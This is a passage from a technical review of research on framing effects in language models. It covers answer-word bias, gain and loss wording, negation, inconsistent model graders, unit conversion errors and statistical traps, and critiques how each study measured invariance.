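A tester can ask a model whether it approves of a course of action and then, in a new session, whether it opposes the same action. A model that answers "no" both times seems to have changed its moral view. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models answered this way far more than people. Huang investigated why, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models at various reasoning settings.

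In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule or harmed someone for the greater good. Huang measured how often a model supported that option when "yes" meant support, then subtracted how often it did so when "no" meant support. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, the most extreme result.

This score came from prompts that listed "yes" before "no". With the order reversed, Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49. The average of the two scores, −0.70, is the effect of the answer word, and half their difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. The model tended to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, he found no clear tendency to affirm or reject the proposal itself (0.04, with a margin of error that included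 zero). His software couldn't read all of this model's answers, so the exact sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern.

The same mistake could easily enter a test of the city programme. If the prompt about lives saved used the question "Do you approve?" and the prompt about risk used "Do you oppose?", a model that favoured the word "no" would seem to reject the programme under the first summary and support it under the second.

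Balancing the question and the order of the answers can still miss a bias. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, too close to zero to count as a bias. But with neutral labels, it had a strong tendency (0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed. Affirming in a yes-or-no question always means answering "yes", so a bias against the word can cancel out a bias toward affirming.

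Huang also removed the answer options and had models state their decisions in their own words. Two other models then classified each response. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned the same response to opposite options. The decisions also correlated well with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. For the city programme, a tester could use free-text answers to check the multiple-choice results.

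### Refusals, forced choices and famous problems

Refusals need their own category. Suppose a model outputs "fund" in 60 runs and "reject" in 40 under one summary, but outputs "fund" in 60, "reject" in 10 and refuses in 30 under the other. Dropping the refusals would give approval rates of 60% and 86%, although the model chose "fund" equally often and the only change was that some rejections became refusals. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* handles refusals with a standard follow-up message asking the model to choose. The resulting answer is to a different prompt, so the tester should report it separately.

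Forcing a choice can create a preference that doesn't otherwise appear. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The four-point scale may exaggerate slight preferences, but the neutral answers on the five-point scale could be evasive. The companion test can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that also chooses "no preference" between saving 10 people and saving 1,000 is avoiding the question.

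Models may also recognize a famous problem from their training data and reproduce the textbook result or the textbook correction. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that the disease problem is in the training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for recognition by naming the experiment in only some prompts and by using both the original problems and invented equivalents. In gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The effect was larger for an invented logistics failure than for the original disease problem, a difference that memorized wording can't easily explain. The name may have cued the model to produce the expected behaviour, so a tester should leave it out even when the scenario is new.

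## Model experiments on gain, loss and negative wording

Most published tests of invariance in language models compare gain wording with loss wording, or a plain statement with its negation. Reported effects range from none to a complete reversal. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from which answers the researchers allowed and from prompt pairs that weren't quite equivalent.

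### Early results

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave the disease problem to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote 704 prompts, varying the population from 60 to 6,000 and the gamble's chance of saving everyone from one-sixth to five-sixths. When that chance was below one half, as in the original problem, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time in the "save" wording and 60.0% of the time in the "die" wording. When the chance was above one half, the model usually gambled under both wordings (84.4% and 93.8%), so the gap between them shrank from 49 percentage points to 9.

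The certain option always included "exactly", as in "Exactly 200 people will be saved", so the "at least" reading can't explain the gap. But like the traditional wording, it still omitted what would happen to the other 400 people.

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave clinical cases to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and instructed them to answer as various kinds of clinician. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the case gave survival statistics and 12% of the time when it gave mortality statistics. The kind of clinician made little difference. Wang and Redelmeier tested ten cognitive biases, and the effects were generally larger than those earlier studies had found in practising clinicians.

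Companies have since replaced all of these models several times over, so the results are mainly useful as history.

### Advice with room for "uncertain"

FrameBench-HPS, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 240 scenarios that read like ordinary requests for advice. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with four chances of success, from 20% to 80%. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

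The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%). Nearly all the other changes were small shifts towards caution. Between gain and loss wording, the model went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681, which together make up 92% of all changes.

Every model showed the effect. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of comparisons. The rates for the others were 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. These six averaged about 27%.

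The models also rated how risky each action was, from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points on average when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people also scored 140 pairs of written responses without knowing which wording had produced which response. They judged that the advice presented the action as riskier after loss wording (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

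The two probabilities in each pair are exact complements, but the two versions may not carry the same information. The prompts are in the first person, and nothing in them indicates that the wording was random. A user who writes about the chance of failure may already have doubts, and a good adviser might respond to those doubts. Some of the 32.4% could therefore reflect a reasonable inference about the user. The effect mostly disappeared when every prompt stated both probabilities, but this fits either a bias from wording or a reasonable inference, because stating both also removes any hint of what the user is worried about.

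The scenarios are also vague. A "positive financial outcome" could be a profit of $10 or $1 million, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer to many of these questions, and a slight change in wording may be enough to change the answer of a model that doesn't strongly favor one. Zhang and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which can make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

### Forced choices, with and without more information

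*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* required its models to choose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option preserved a third of what was at stake, and the risky option preserved either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. Depending on the condition, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. In another condition it got no cards. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording than under gain wording.

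| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

With no cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. The certain option mentioned only the people saved or only the people lost, as in the usual wording, so the fair comparison is with the gap of about 24 points that DeKay found in humans with that wording. Gemini's gap was close to the human gap, and Llama's was more than three times as large.

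The cards seem to help a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that they made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as side effects or a later start, and the models nearly always opened the worst-case card when they could open three or four. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time, so reasons for caution could change their answers mainly under loss wording. This would narrow the gap even if the wording still affected the models just as much. The cards also described the outcomes as both kept and lost, so a model that read several of them saw both frames.

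The drop from no cards to two is also hard to attribute to the cards themselves, because the models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them. Between two and four cards, where the models always answered in two steps, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Paraphrasing the scenarios without changing the frame also moved the gap with no cards by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. The experiments used only four scenarios, so the figures in the table could be quite different for other topics.

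The researchers also gave the scenarios and cards to 198 students at Penn State. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear gap. The students decided for themselves how many cards to open, so the comparison can't show that reading more reduces framing effects in people. They also saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and always before the storm and the wildfire, which they saw only as losses. The 20-point gap might therefore reflect the topics or the students' fatigue, so it isn't a reliable human baseline.

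### Pairs that may not be equivalent

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families, far more than any other study here, with 20 runs of each prompt. The models had to vote for option A or option B in a situation where some voters might die.

In one version, every living human must choose between A and B, and the wording addresses the voter personally: "If you choose option A, you will survive." A voter who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. The other version describes outcomes for the group. If more than half choose A, the people who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. Models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the personal version and 68.8% with the group version.

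Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and list each voter's fate in every case to prove it. The list is correct if the reader assumes that nobody dies unless a rule requires it. That is a natural assumption, but neither prompt includes it, so the versions are not strictly equivalent. The personal version doesn't cover what happens to people who chose B if B reaches 50%, so it never mentions that a vote for B could help to save everyone. The group version doesn't guarantee that people who chose A are safe if A wins. It also omits the sentence about every living human having to choose, and it has no rule for a tie.

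Even with the gaps filled, a model could reasonably answer the two versions differently if it treated the wording as evidence about how others will vote. Choosing A is always safe. The reason to choose B is to help it reach a majority and so protect the others who chose it, which makes more sense if many people are likely to choose it. Suppose everyone reads the same prompt, and 5% choose B after the personal version but 70% do after the group version. Someone who chooses B will probably die without saving anyone in the first case, but will survive along with everyone else in the second.

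The 64.5-point gap is therefore strong evidence that wording can steer models, but weak evidence that they violate invariance. Model families still differed widely. Mistral's models never chose B in the personal version and always chose it in the group version. Anthropic's Claude models never chose B in the personal version and never chose A in the group version, though they gave no usable answer in more than a quarter of runs overall. DeepSeek's models moved only from 25% to 35%, which wasn't statistically significant.

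According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. One experiment in Payne's *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025) changes the facts. Five models advised a coach with two minutes left in a championship game. They chose the riskiest tactic 1% of the time when the game was tied and 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. Payne gave the tactics the same expected number of points in both versions, but the coach's goal is to win the game. A team that is 15 points behind will almost certainly lose if it plays safe, so it has a good reason to gamble.

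Payne's other scenarios suggest that the topic matters as much as the frame. In a scenario about changing careers, the models chose the safe option 87% of the time under loss wording and 42% under gain wording, the opposite of the usual pattern.

### "Should not" and "non-toxic"

Negation seems easier to test than gains and losses, because anyone who agrees that a person should do something ought to disagree that the person should not do it. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models this way on 14 ethical dilemmas, including one about stealing to pay for medical care. They asked each model 30 times whether it agreed or disagreed with each of four forms of a decision, and counted disagreement with a negative form as support for the action. A model's score on a dilemma was its highest rate of support across the four forms minus its lowest, so 0 meant perfect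 consistency and 1 meant a complete reversal.

The average score was 0.52, where lower is better. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.81, much worse than the commercial models' average of 0.36.

These scores probably overstate the inconsistency. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can disagree with both "they should" and "they should not" without contradiction. The scoring method also counts random variation as inconsistency. A model that answered every form at random would still score about 0.19 on average, because the highest of four noisy rates will usually be well above the lowest.

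The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the score. In the table, X is the action and "goal" is what it would achieve.

| Proposed decision | US commercial models disagreed | Chinese commercial models disagreed | Small open-weight models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do X | 75% | 69% | 71% |
| They should not do X | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| Goal, even if X | 66% | 66% | 54% |
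| Not goal, if X | 61% | 49% | 97% |

The small models mostly disagreed with both the action and its negation. Elkins and Chun suggest that such models react to a phrase like "rob the store" and overlook the "not". But a habit of answering "disagree", similar to the preference for "no" that Huang found in some larger models, would produce much the same figures. Neutral answer labels could have distinguished between these explanations.

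The commercial models handled the simple negation better. After conversion to support for the action, the US models' support was 25% under "should" compared with 40% under "should not", and the Chinese models' was 31% compared with 27%. These averages could hide opposite shifts in individual dilemmas. Support was highest under the fourth form, at 61% for the US models and 49% for the Chinese models, but this form is also the hardest to interpret. Disagreement with "not goal, if X" might reflect support for reaching the goal some other way.

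Negation also affects models that grade the output of other models, which developers increasingly use in place of human graders. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 such graders whether each of 1,000 texts was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. GPT-5 contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions for 2.1% of the texts, a rate low enough that it could mostly reflect how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Its average contradiction rate was 5.8% across this task and three others, which covered truthfulness, grammar and whether a response would help someone reach a prohibited goal.

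Some smaller graders gave contradictory answers more often than the 50% that coin flips would produce. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 66%, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged 8%. But size didn't guarantee consistency: Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers to 71% of the toxicity questions and 4% of the grammar questions, while a model half its size did so for 6% of both. Most of the Llama models leaned towards answering "yes", and the OpenAI models leaned slightly towards "no".

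Hwang and colleagues distinguish their test from gain and loss framing. The test also involves little weighing of one good against another, since a sentence is either grammatical or not. But a grader's errors can indirectly affect value judgments. If a developer trains a model on a grader's verdicts, and the verdict on a response depends on whether the question was "Is this harmful?" or "Is this harmless?", the new model's values will depend partly on that wording.

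### Sentences that people actually wrote

Most of these tests use invented scenarios, but Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, started with 1,000 real sentences that were clearly positive or negative. They recast each in a positive or negative light, then had people and eleven models judge the sentiment of the new version. Every model's responses correlated with people's, at 0.52 or higher. Positive recasting influenced both people and models more than negative recasting did. OpenAI's GPT models resembled people the least.

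This is evidence that the effect also occurs outside textbook problems, but it reveals little about invariance. A sentence recast in a negative light may give the reader a good reason to think worse of the situation, and rating sentiment doesn't involve a tradeoff. The measure is also wrong for a judge that is supposed to be invariant, because it rewards matching people's shifts in judgment. A model that ignored the recasting entirely would look like a poor imitation of a person. Lior and colleagues ask whether developers should want models to share this human tendency or lose it.

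### Why the estimates differ so much

Reported effects differ partly because researchers count different things. The headline figure from FrameBench-HPS is the share of recommendations that changed, while the card study reports how much less often a model chose the safe option. Zhang and colleagues list changes that imply loss wording lowered the share of "yes" answers by roughly 8 to 11 points and raised the share of "no" answers by roughly 17 to 20 points. One set of answers can therefore yield figures of less than 1%, about 10 points, nearly 20 points or 32%.

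An "uncertain" option also changes the behaviour being measured. If a model must choose between two options, a slight push near the point of indifference reverses its answer. With "uncertain" in the middle, the same push usually moves the model by only one step, so reversals become rare. But the model now has two boundaries to cross instead of one, so its answer may change more often overall.

Newer models aren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5 changed its advice about half as often as GPT-4o-mini, but slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini. In the card study, GPT-4.1 had a larger gap than the older GPT-4o when neither could read cards. GPT-5.2 averaged about 0.41 across the domains of the negation audit, twice GPT-5.1's score.

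The evidence on reasoning is mixed too. In the voting study, the share of votes for B differed between the versions by 76 points in runs without visible reasoning and 25 points in runs with it. Wang and Zhang treat this result as exploratory. It doesn't compare the same models with reasoning on and off, so other differences between the models may explain it. In the negation audit, the score of xAI's Grok 4.1 improved from 0.48 to 0.23 with reasoning, but other models improved less and some got worse on particular dilemmas. In other tests of risky choice, framing has largely not affected reasoning models, but GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its advice in a third of the FrameBench comparisons.

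Familiar problems can distort the results in either direction. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, almost all of the remaining framing effect came from the loss version of the outbreak scenario, where the safe option was "400 people will die for certain." GPT-4.1 chose that option 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, while both chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every other scenario. The models may have been reproducing a pattern from the famous disease problem or reacting to the explicit mention of deaths.

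When Bose named the experiment in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B's gap between gain and loss wording on the disease problem rose from 2 points to 62. The 2-point gap isn't strong evidence of invariance, because without the name the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings. If the gamble had been more attractive, the model might have been close enough to indifferent for the wording to matter. Bose also found that one sentence describing the model as sceptical and independent-minded could reverse the effect. With that sentence and the experiment's name in the prompt, the model chose the certain option 32 points less often under gain wording than under loss wording.

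### Which models these results cover

None of these studies reports a result for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026. For gain and loss wording, the most recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models with individual results are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all tested in FrameBench-HPS. The negation audit tested models up to GPT-5.2, and Huang's work on "yes" and "no" included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The card study didn't include Anthropic's models, and none of the models it tested reasoned before answering. The voting study reports results only by model family, not by version.

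Consistency on one kind of wording does not reliably predict consistency on another. Gemini 3 Flash was perfectly consistent in the negation audit, but it changed its advice in 23% of the comparisons between gain and loss wordings.

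## Model experiments on statistics, units and aggregation

Changing the statistic, unit or grouping usually leaves the reader with some arithmetic to do, while changing from gain to loss wording mostly doesn't. Six recent studies show how models handle the first kind of change, but most of their questions have a correct answer, such as which of two lengths is greater, so they mainly test whether a model gets the quantities right. None compares a model's judgments of whether a programme is worth its cost when the same situation is described with a relative or an absolute risk reduction, a rate or a total, a daily or a yearly cost, or a mean or a median. Nor do they compare lives saved with life-years gained, or a decision about one patient with the same decision about a group. Psychologists have already run several of these comparisons on people, so the designs exist.

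### Misreading a quantity or valuing it differently

Suppose a model would pay $30 million a year for the city's disease programme when the prompt gives the benefit as "100 lives saved", but only $12 million when the prompt gives it as a fall in each resident's risk from 0.02% to 0.01%. Both prompts state the population, so the summaries are equivalent. The model may have made a *conversion error*, calculating from the percentages that the programme saves only 40 people. Or it may have made a *weighting error*, correctly calculating that the programme saves 100 people but valuing each life less than it did with the first prompt.

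If x is the number of lives the model derives from a summary and v is the value it gives each life, its price is x × v. The ratio of its prices under summaries f and g is then

J(f) ÷ J(g) = (x_f ÷ x_g) × (v_f ÷ v_g).

Here the ratio is 2.5. A tester could ask the model, in new sessions, how many lives each summary implies. If it answers 100 and 40, conversion accounts for the whole ratio, and if it answers 100 both times, weighting accounts for all of it. If it answers 100 and 80, conversion contributes a factor of 1.25 and weighting a factor of 2.

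A correct answer to that question shows only that the model can do the conversion, and it may still skip this step when not asked. The tester should therefore also run a version that requires the model to calculate the number of lives before it names a price. If the gap disappears, the model had probably been skipping the conversion or getting it wrong. If the gap remains although the model wrote "100 lives" both times, the model is giving the same quantity different weights, which better arithmetic won't fix.

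### Stated odds and past results

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between paired gambles, with three pairs in all. Some versions stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
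| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the payoffs were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. This made 324 questions per model, and they ran each one ten times. They then correlated the model's choices with those of an imaginary agent who always takes the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns of choices match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

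The leading companies' models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff-maximizing agent. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles where people tend not to choose the option with the higher average payoff. Swapping the order of the two options, which doesn't change the choice itself, hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

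When lists of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. The conversational models moved sharply away from maximizing payoffs, as did nearly all the open-weight models, including the reasoning ones. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't guarantee that it will treat a list like a probability. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing payoffs when they saw the lists.

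These gaps aren't clear evidence against invariance, because the lists were random samples. In 20 plays of the first pair, the most likely number of wins is 6 for option A and 7 for option B. A reader who saw those results would calculate average payoffs of $30.00 for A and $33.60 for B and could sensibly choose B, even though A is slightly better. The leading conversational models came closer to maximizing payoffs with 100 past results than with 20, as we'd expect if sampling noise caused part of the gap. A stricter test would use lists with exactly 33 wins in 100 and tell the model that the proportions are exact.

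Ge and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing and that conversational models are not. Unlike the two versions of the disease problem, however, their gain and loss versions describe different situations, because a prize of $100 becomes a loss of $100. Their consistency score is highest when a model that picks an option as a gain rejects it as a loss. Someone who takes a certain gain of $3,500 and then gambles to avoid a certain loss of $3,500 would get a perfect score on that pair, although this is the pattern that prospect theory was meant to explain. A cautious person who prefers certainty both times would get zero. This may be why people scored much better than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers.

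Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the key factor separating the two groups of models. They compared open-weight models that came in both a conversational and a reasoning version, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, and found that the reasoning version was consistently closer to the payoff-maximizing agent. For the Olmo 3 family, they also tested copies saved partway through training. The difference was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect.

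The comparison is suggestive, but the developers of the conversational 7B Olmo model started its first stage from a copy of the reasoning version. It had therefore already received the reasoning training and still became conversational, so that training can't be enough by itself. Writing out a calculation before choosing may be what matters, but the experiment doesn't settle this. One instruction asked for the choice "plus" a mathematical explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Many conversational models came closer to maximizing payoffs with a one-sentence explanation than with a mathematical one.

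The study also can't separate conversion from weighting, because the prompts asked for a choice and not for an estimate of the odds. A model that chose differently after reading a list may have misjudged the odds, or judged them correctly but weighted them differently. Choosing an option with a lower average payoff isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sensible person may prefer a certain $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000.

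### Percentages, frequencies and answer scales

Doctors and jurors often have to combine a base rate with a piece of evidence. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3%.

People given percentages often neglect the base rate and greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is sick. They do better with frequencies. If 90 sick people and 990 healthy people out of 10,000 test positive, then 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive, or 8.3%, are sick.

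*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compared the two formats in 20 scenarios, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two reasoning settings). When the models gave a single estimate, it tracked the base rate almost perfectly in both formats. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, was off by an average of only about 0.02 percentage points in the percentage format.

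So if these models prefer one format over the other, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, at least when the prompt lays the numbers out plainly. But when a follow-up experiment put similar problems into short stories and asked Qwen3-8B for one estimate from 0 to 100, its average error was 37 points. Although the follow-up had only eight stories and accessed the model through a different service, an error that large suggests that success on plainly stated problems is weak evidence of success on messier ones.

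Another experiment in the same study closely resembles the diagnostic test described earlier. It gave four models matched problems about the overall success rate of a population of two groups. One version stated each group's success rate and the other its failure rate, but both asked for the chance of success. For example, if 60% of people are in a group that succeeds 50% of the time and 40% are in a group that succeeds 40% of the time, the answer is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. The other version would state failure rates of 50% and 60%, so a reader would have to subtract from 100% at some point to get the same answer.

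When the models answered directly, their estimates under the two wordings differed by 9.22 points on average. Both the difference and the error were 0.00 when the models were prompted to work through the arithmetic first, so the whole gap came from a failure to calculate. In a study of gain and loss wording that collected only approval or disapproval, researchers could have mistaken the same failure for a difference in values.

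The unit of the *answer* matters too. In another experiment, the four models estimated probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. Their average error, converted back to percentages, was between 6.8 and 11.5 points higher. A tester who asks for the most the city should pay in total, and then for the most each resident should pay per day, changes the answer's scale as well as the summary. If the two prices don't match, the model may have had trouble with the second scale. It would be safer to vary how the prompt states the cost and the benefit but ask for the answer in the same unit every time.

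### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, put questions like this to seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how close each comparison was with a margin. If the two numbers are r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂, the margin is

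log(r₁ ÷ r₂) + log(s₁ ÷ s₂).

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is 1.96 and the unit part is −2 in base-10 logarithms. The margin is their sum, −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models were accurate when the margin was large in either direction, but their accuracy fell sharply when the margin was near zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than comparisons within one system, and metric lengths were generally easier than imperial ones. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question and with whether the prompt used "m" or "meter".

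A model that converted both quantities to metres before comparing them might also do poorly on close cases. To test whether the models did this, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, the true margin explained 69% of the variation in preference, while two crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 82%. In close comparisons, where one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true margin explained only 2% and the two cues explained 76%. The model seems to have added up separate cues from the number and the unit without fully combining them into a length. Altering the models' internal activity along the directions for these two cues also shifted the answers more effectively than the alternatives the researchers tried.

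The same habit could cause errors in comparisons of public spending. Suppose one programme costs 6 cents per resident a day, or $21.90 a year, and another costs $20 per resident a year. The first is more expensive, but 20 is larger than 6. The margin is about 0.04 in size, as close as in the example with centimetres and metres. Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, so this is a guess about costs, and a larger model that writes out the conversion may have no difficulty. Their experiment detects only conversion errors, because its comparisons don't depend on how much anyone values a given length or mass.

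*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on data files altered in 12 ways that left the correct answer the same. The alterations included converting numbers and relabeling their units, shuffling rows, and splitting a table in two. On questions a model had answered correctly with the original file, the alterations caused errors in 9.1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the eight models.

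Those averages cover all 12 alterations, so they don't show how often a change of units caused the error. Every model did worst on the alteration that added rows explicitly marked as not being observations. Some of the errors may also come from variation between repeated runs. A model that gets each question right nine times in ten, whatever the format, would fail 10% of the altered versions of questions it had once answered correctly.

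### Missing facts and combined groups

A model given a partial summary should ask about what is missing. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing evidence that a question depended on, or by adding conflicting values for the same fact. A model got full marks if it gave a valid reason for declining to answer or asking for clarification, and half marks if it noticed the problem but answered anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 24%, and raised no valid objection in about two-thirds of cases. Across all models, the average score was 16% when information was missing and below 1% when the data conflicted.

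When a partial summary omits a baseline, a model may assume one without stating it in its output. A tester could then mistake a difference between assumptions for an error in conversion or weighting.

Combining groups can hide a fact that the reader needs. In the kidney stone data, the treatment that looked better changed once the table separated small stones from large ones. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, among 15 statistical traps. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. Age influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, so the drug should be judged by the results within each age group.

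The benchmark combines these scores with those for Berkson's paradox, a false association created by how cases were selected, such as by studying only hospital patients. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest combined score of ten models, with 41% when it answered from the raw data and 62% when it could write and run code. GPT-4.1 rose from 17% to 47% with code. All ten models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The gains from code suggest that calculation was part of the difficulty. Recognizing the trap was also difficult. Across all 15 traps, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% when the question included guidance on what to look for to 18% when it included no hints.

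The models could also misidentify data as showing Simpson's paradox. When asked whether real data on Dutch research grants showed bias against women, every model tested attributed the raw difference in success rates to either gender or Simpson's paradox, but a careful analysis supported neither explanation.

A smaller demonstration in the same paper shows why a test of invariance needs a companion test in which the facts change. Three models received data about a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The drink improved health in one dataset and harmed it in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash based their conclusions on the name every time, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial under both names and in both datasets, so it appears perfectly invariant to the name even though its answer was wrong for the dataset in which the drink was harmful.

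### Rewritten clinical cases

Decisions about patients come closer to value judgments, because a doctor who orders a test weighs a possible benefit against cost and inconvenience. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students whether patients should manage at home, come in to see a doctor, or receive a test, referral or other resource. The models, which included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, are several generations old.

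Some rewrites changed the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient sound hesitant or excitable. The researchers conclude that these changes affected the models more than the students. They measured this with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the decision on the original case reduces uncertainty about the decision on the rewrite. But mutual information is low for any judge who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends tests for 98% of patients, and whose decisions never change after a rewrite, scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends tests for half of patients, and reverses one in ten decisions of each kind, scores 0.53 bits. Since the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, their low scores on those questions are weak evidence that the rewrites swayed them.

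Other rewrites changed the format of the case descriptions. GPT-4 turned 100 of them into conversations by playing both doctor and patient, then summarized the patient's answers. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often with the summaries than with the original descriptions, and recommended tests or other resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations stayed about the same. The students also reversed individual decisions more often, but no student saw two versions of the same case, so some of those reversals are disagreements between students.

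The rewritten cases may have omitted or obscured clinical facts, as Gourabathina and colleagues suggest. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so a symptom or test result that never came up could drop out of the summary. If so, the students were judging what looked like milder cases and were right to recommend fewer tests. A model that recommends a test for nearly everyone would give the same advice with or without the missing symptom, so the results do not show that the models were the better judges.

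## Values inferred from many choices: utilities, exchange rates and prices

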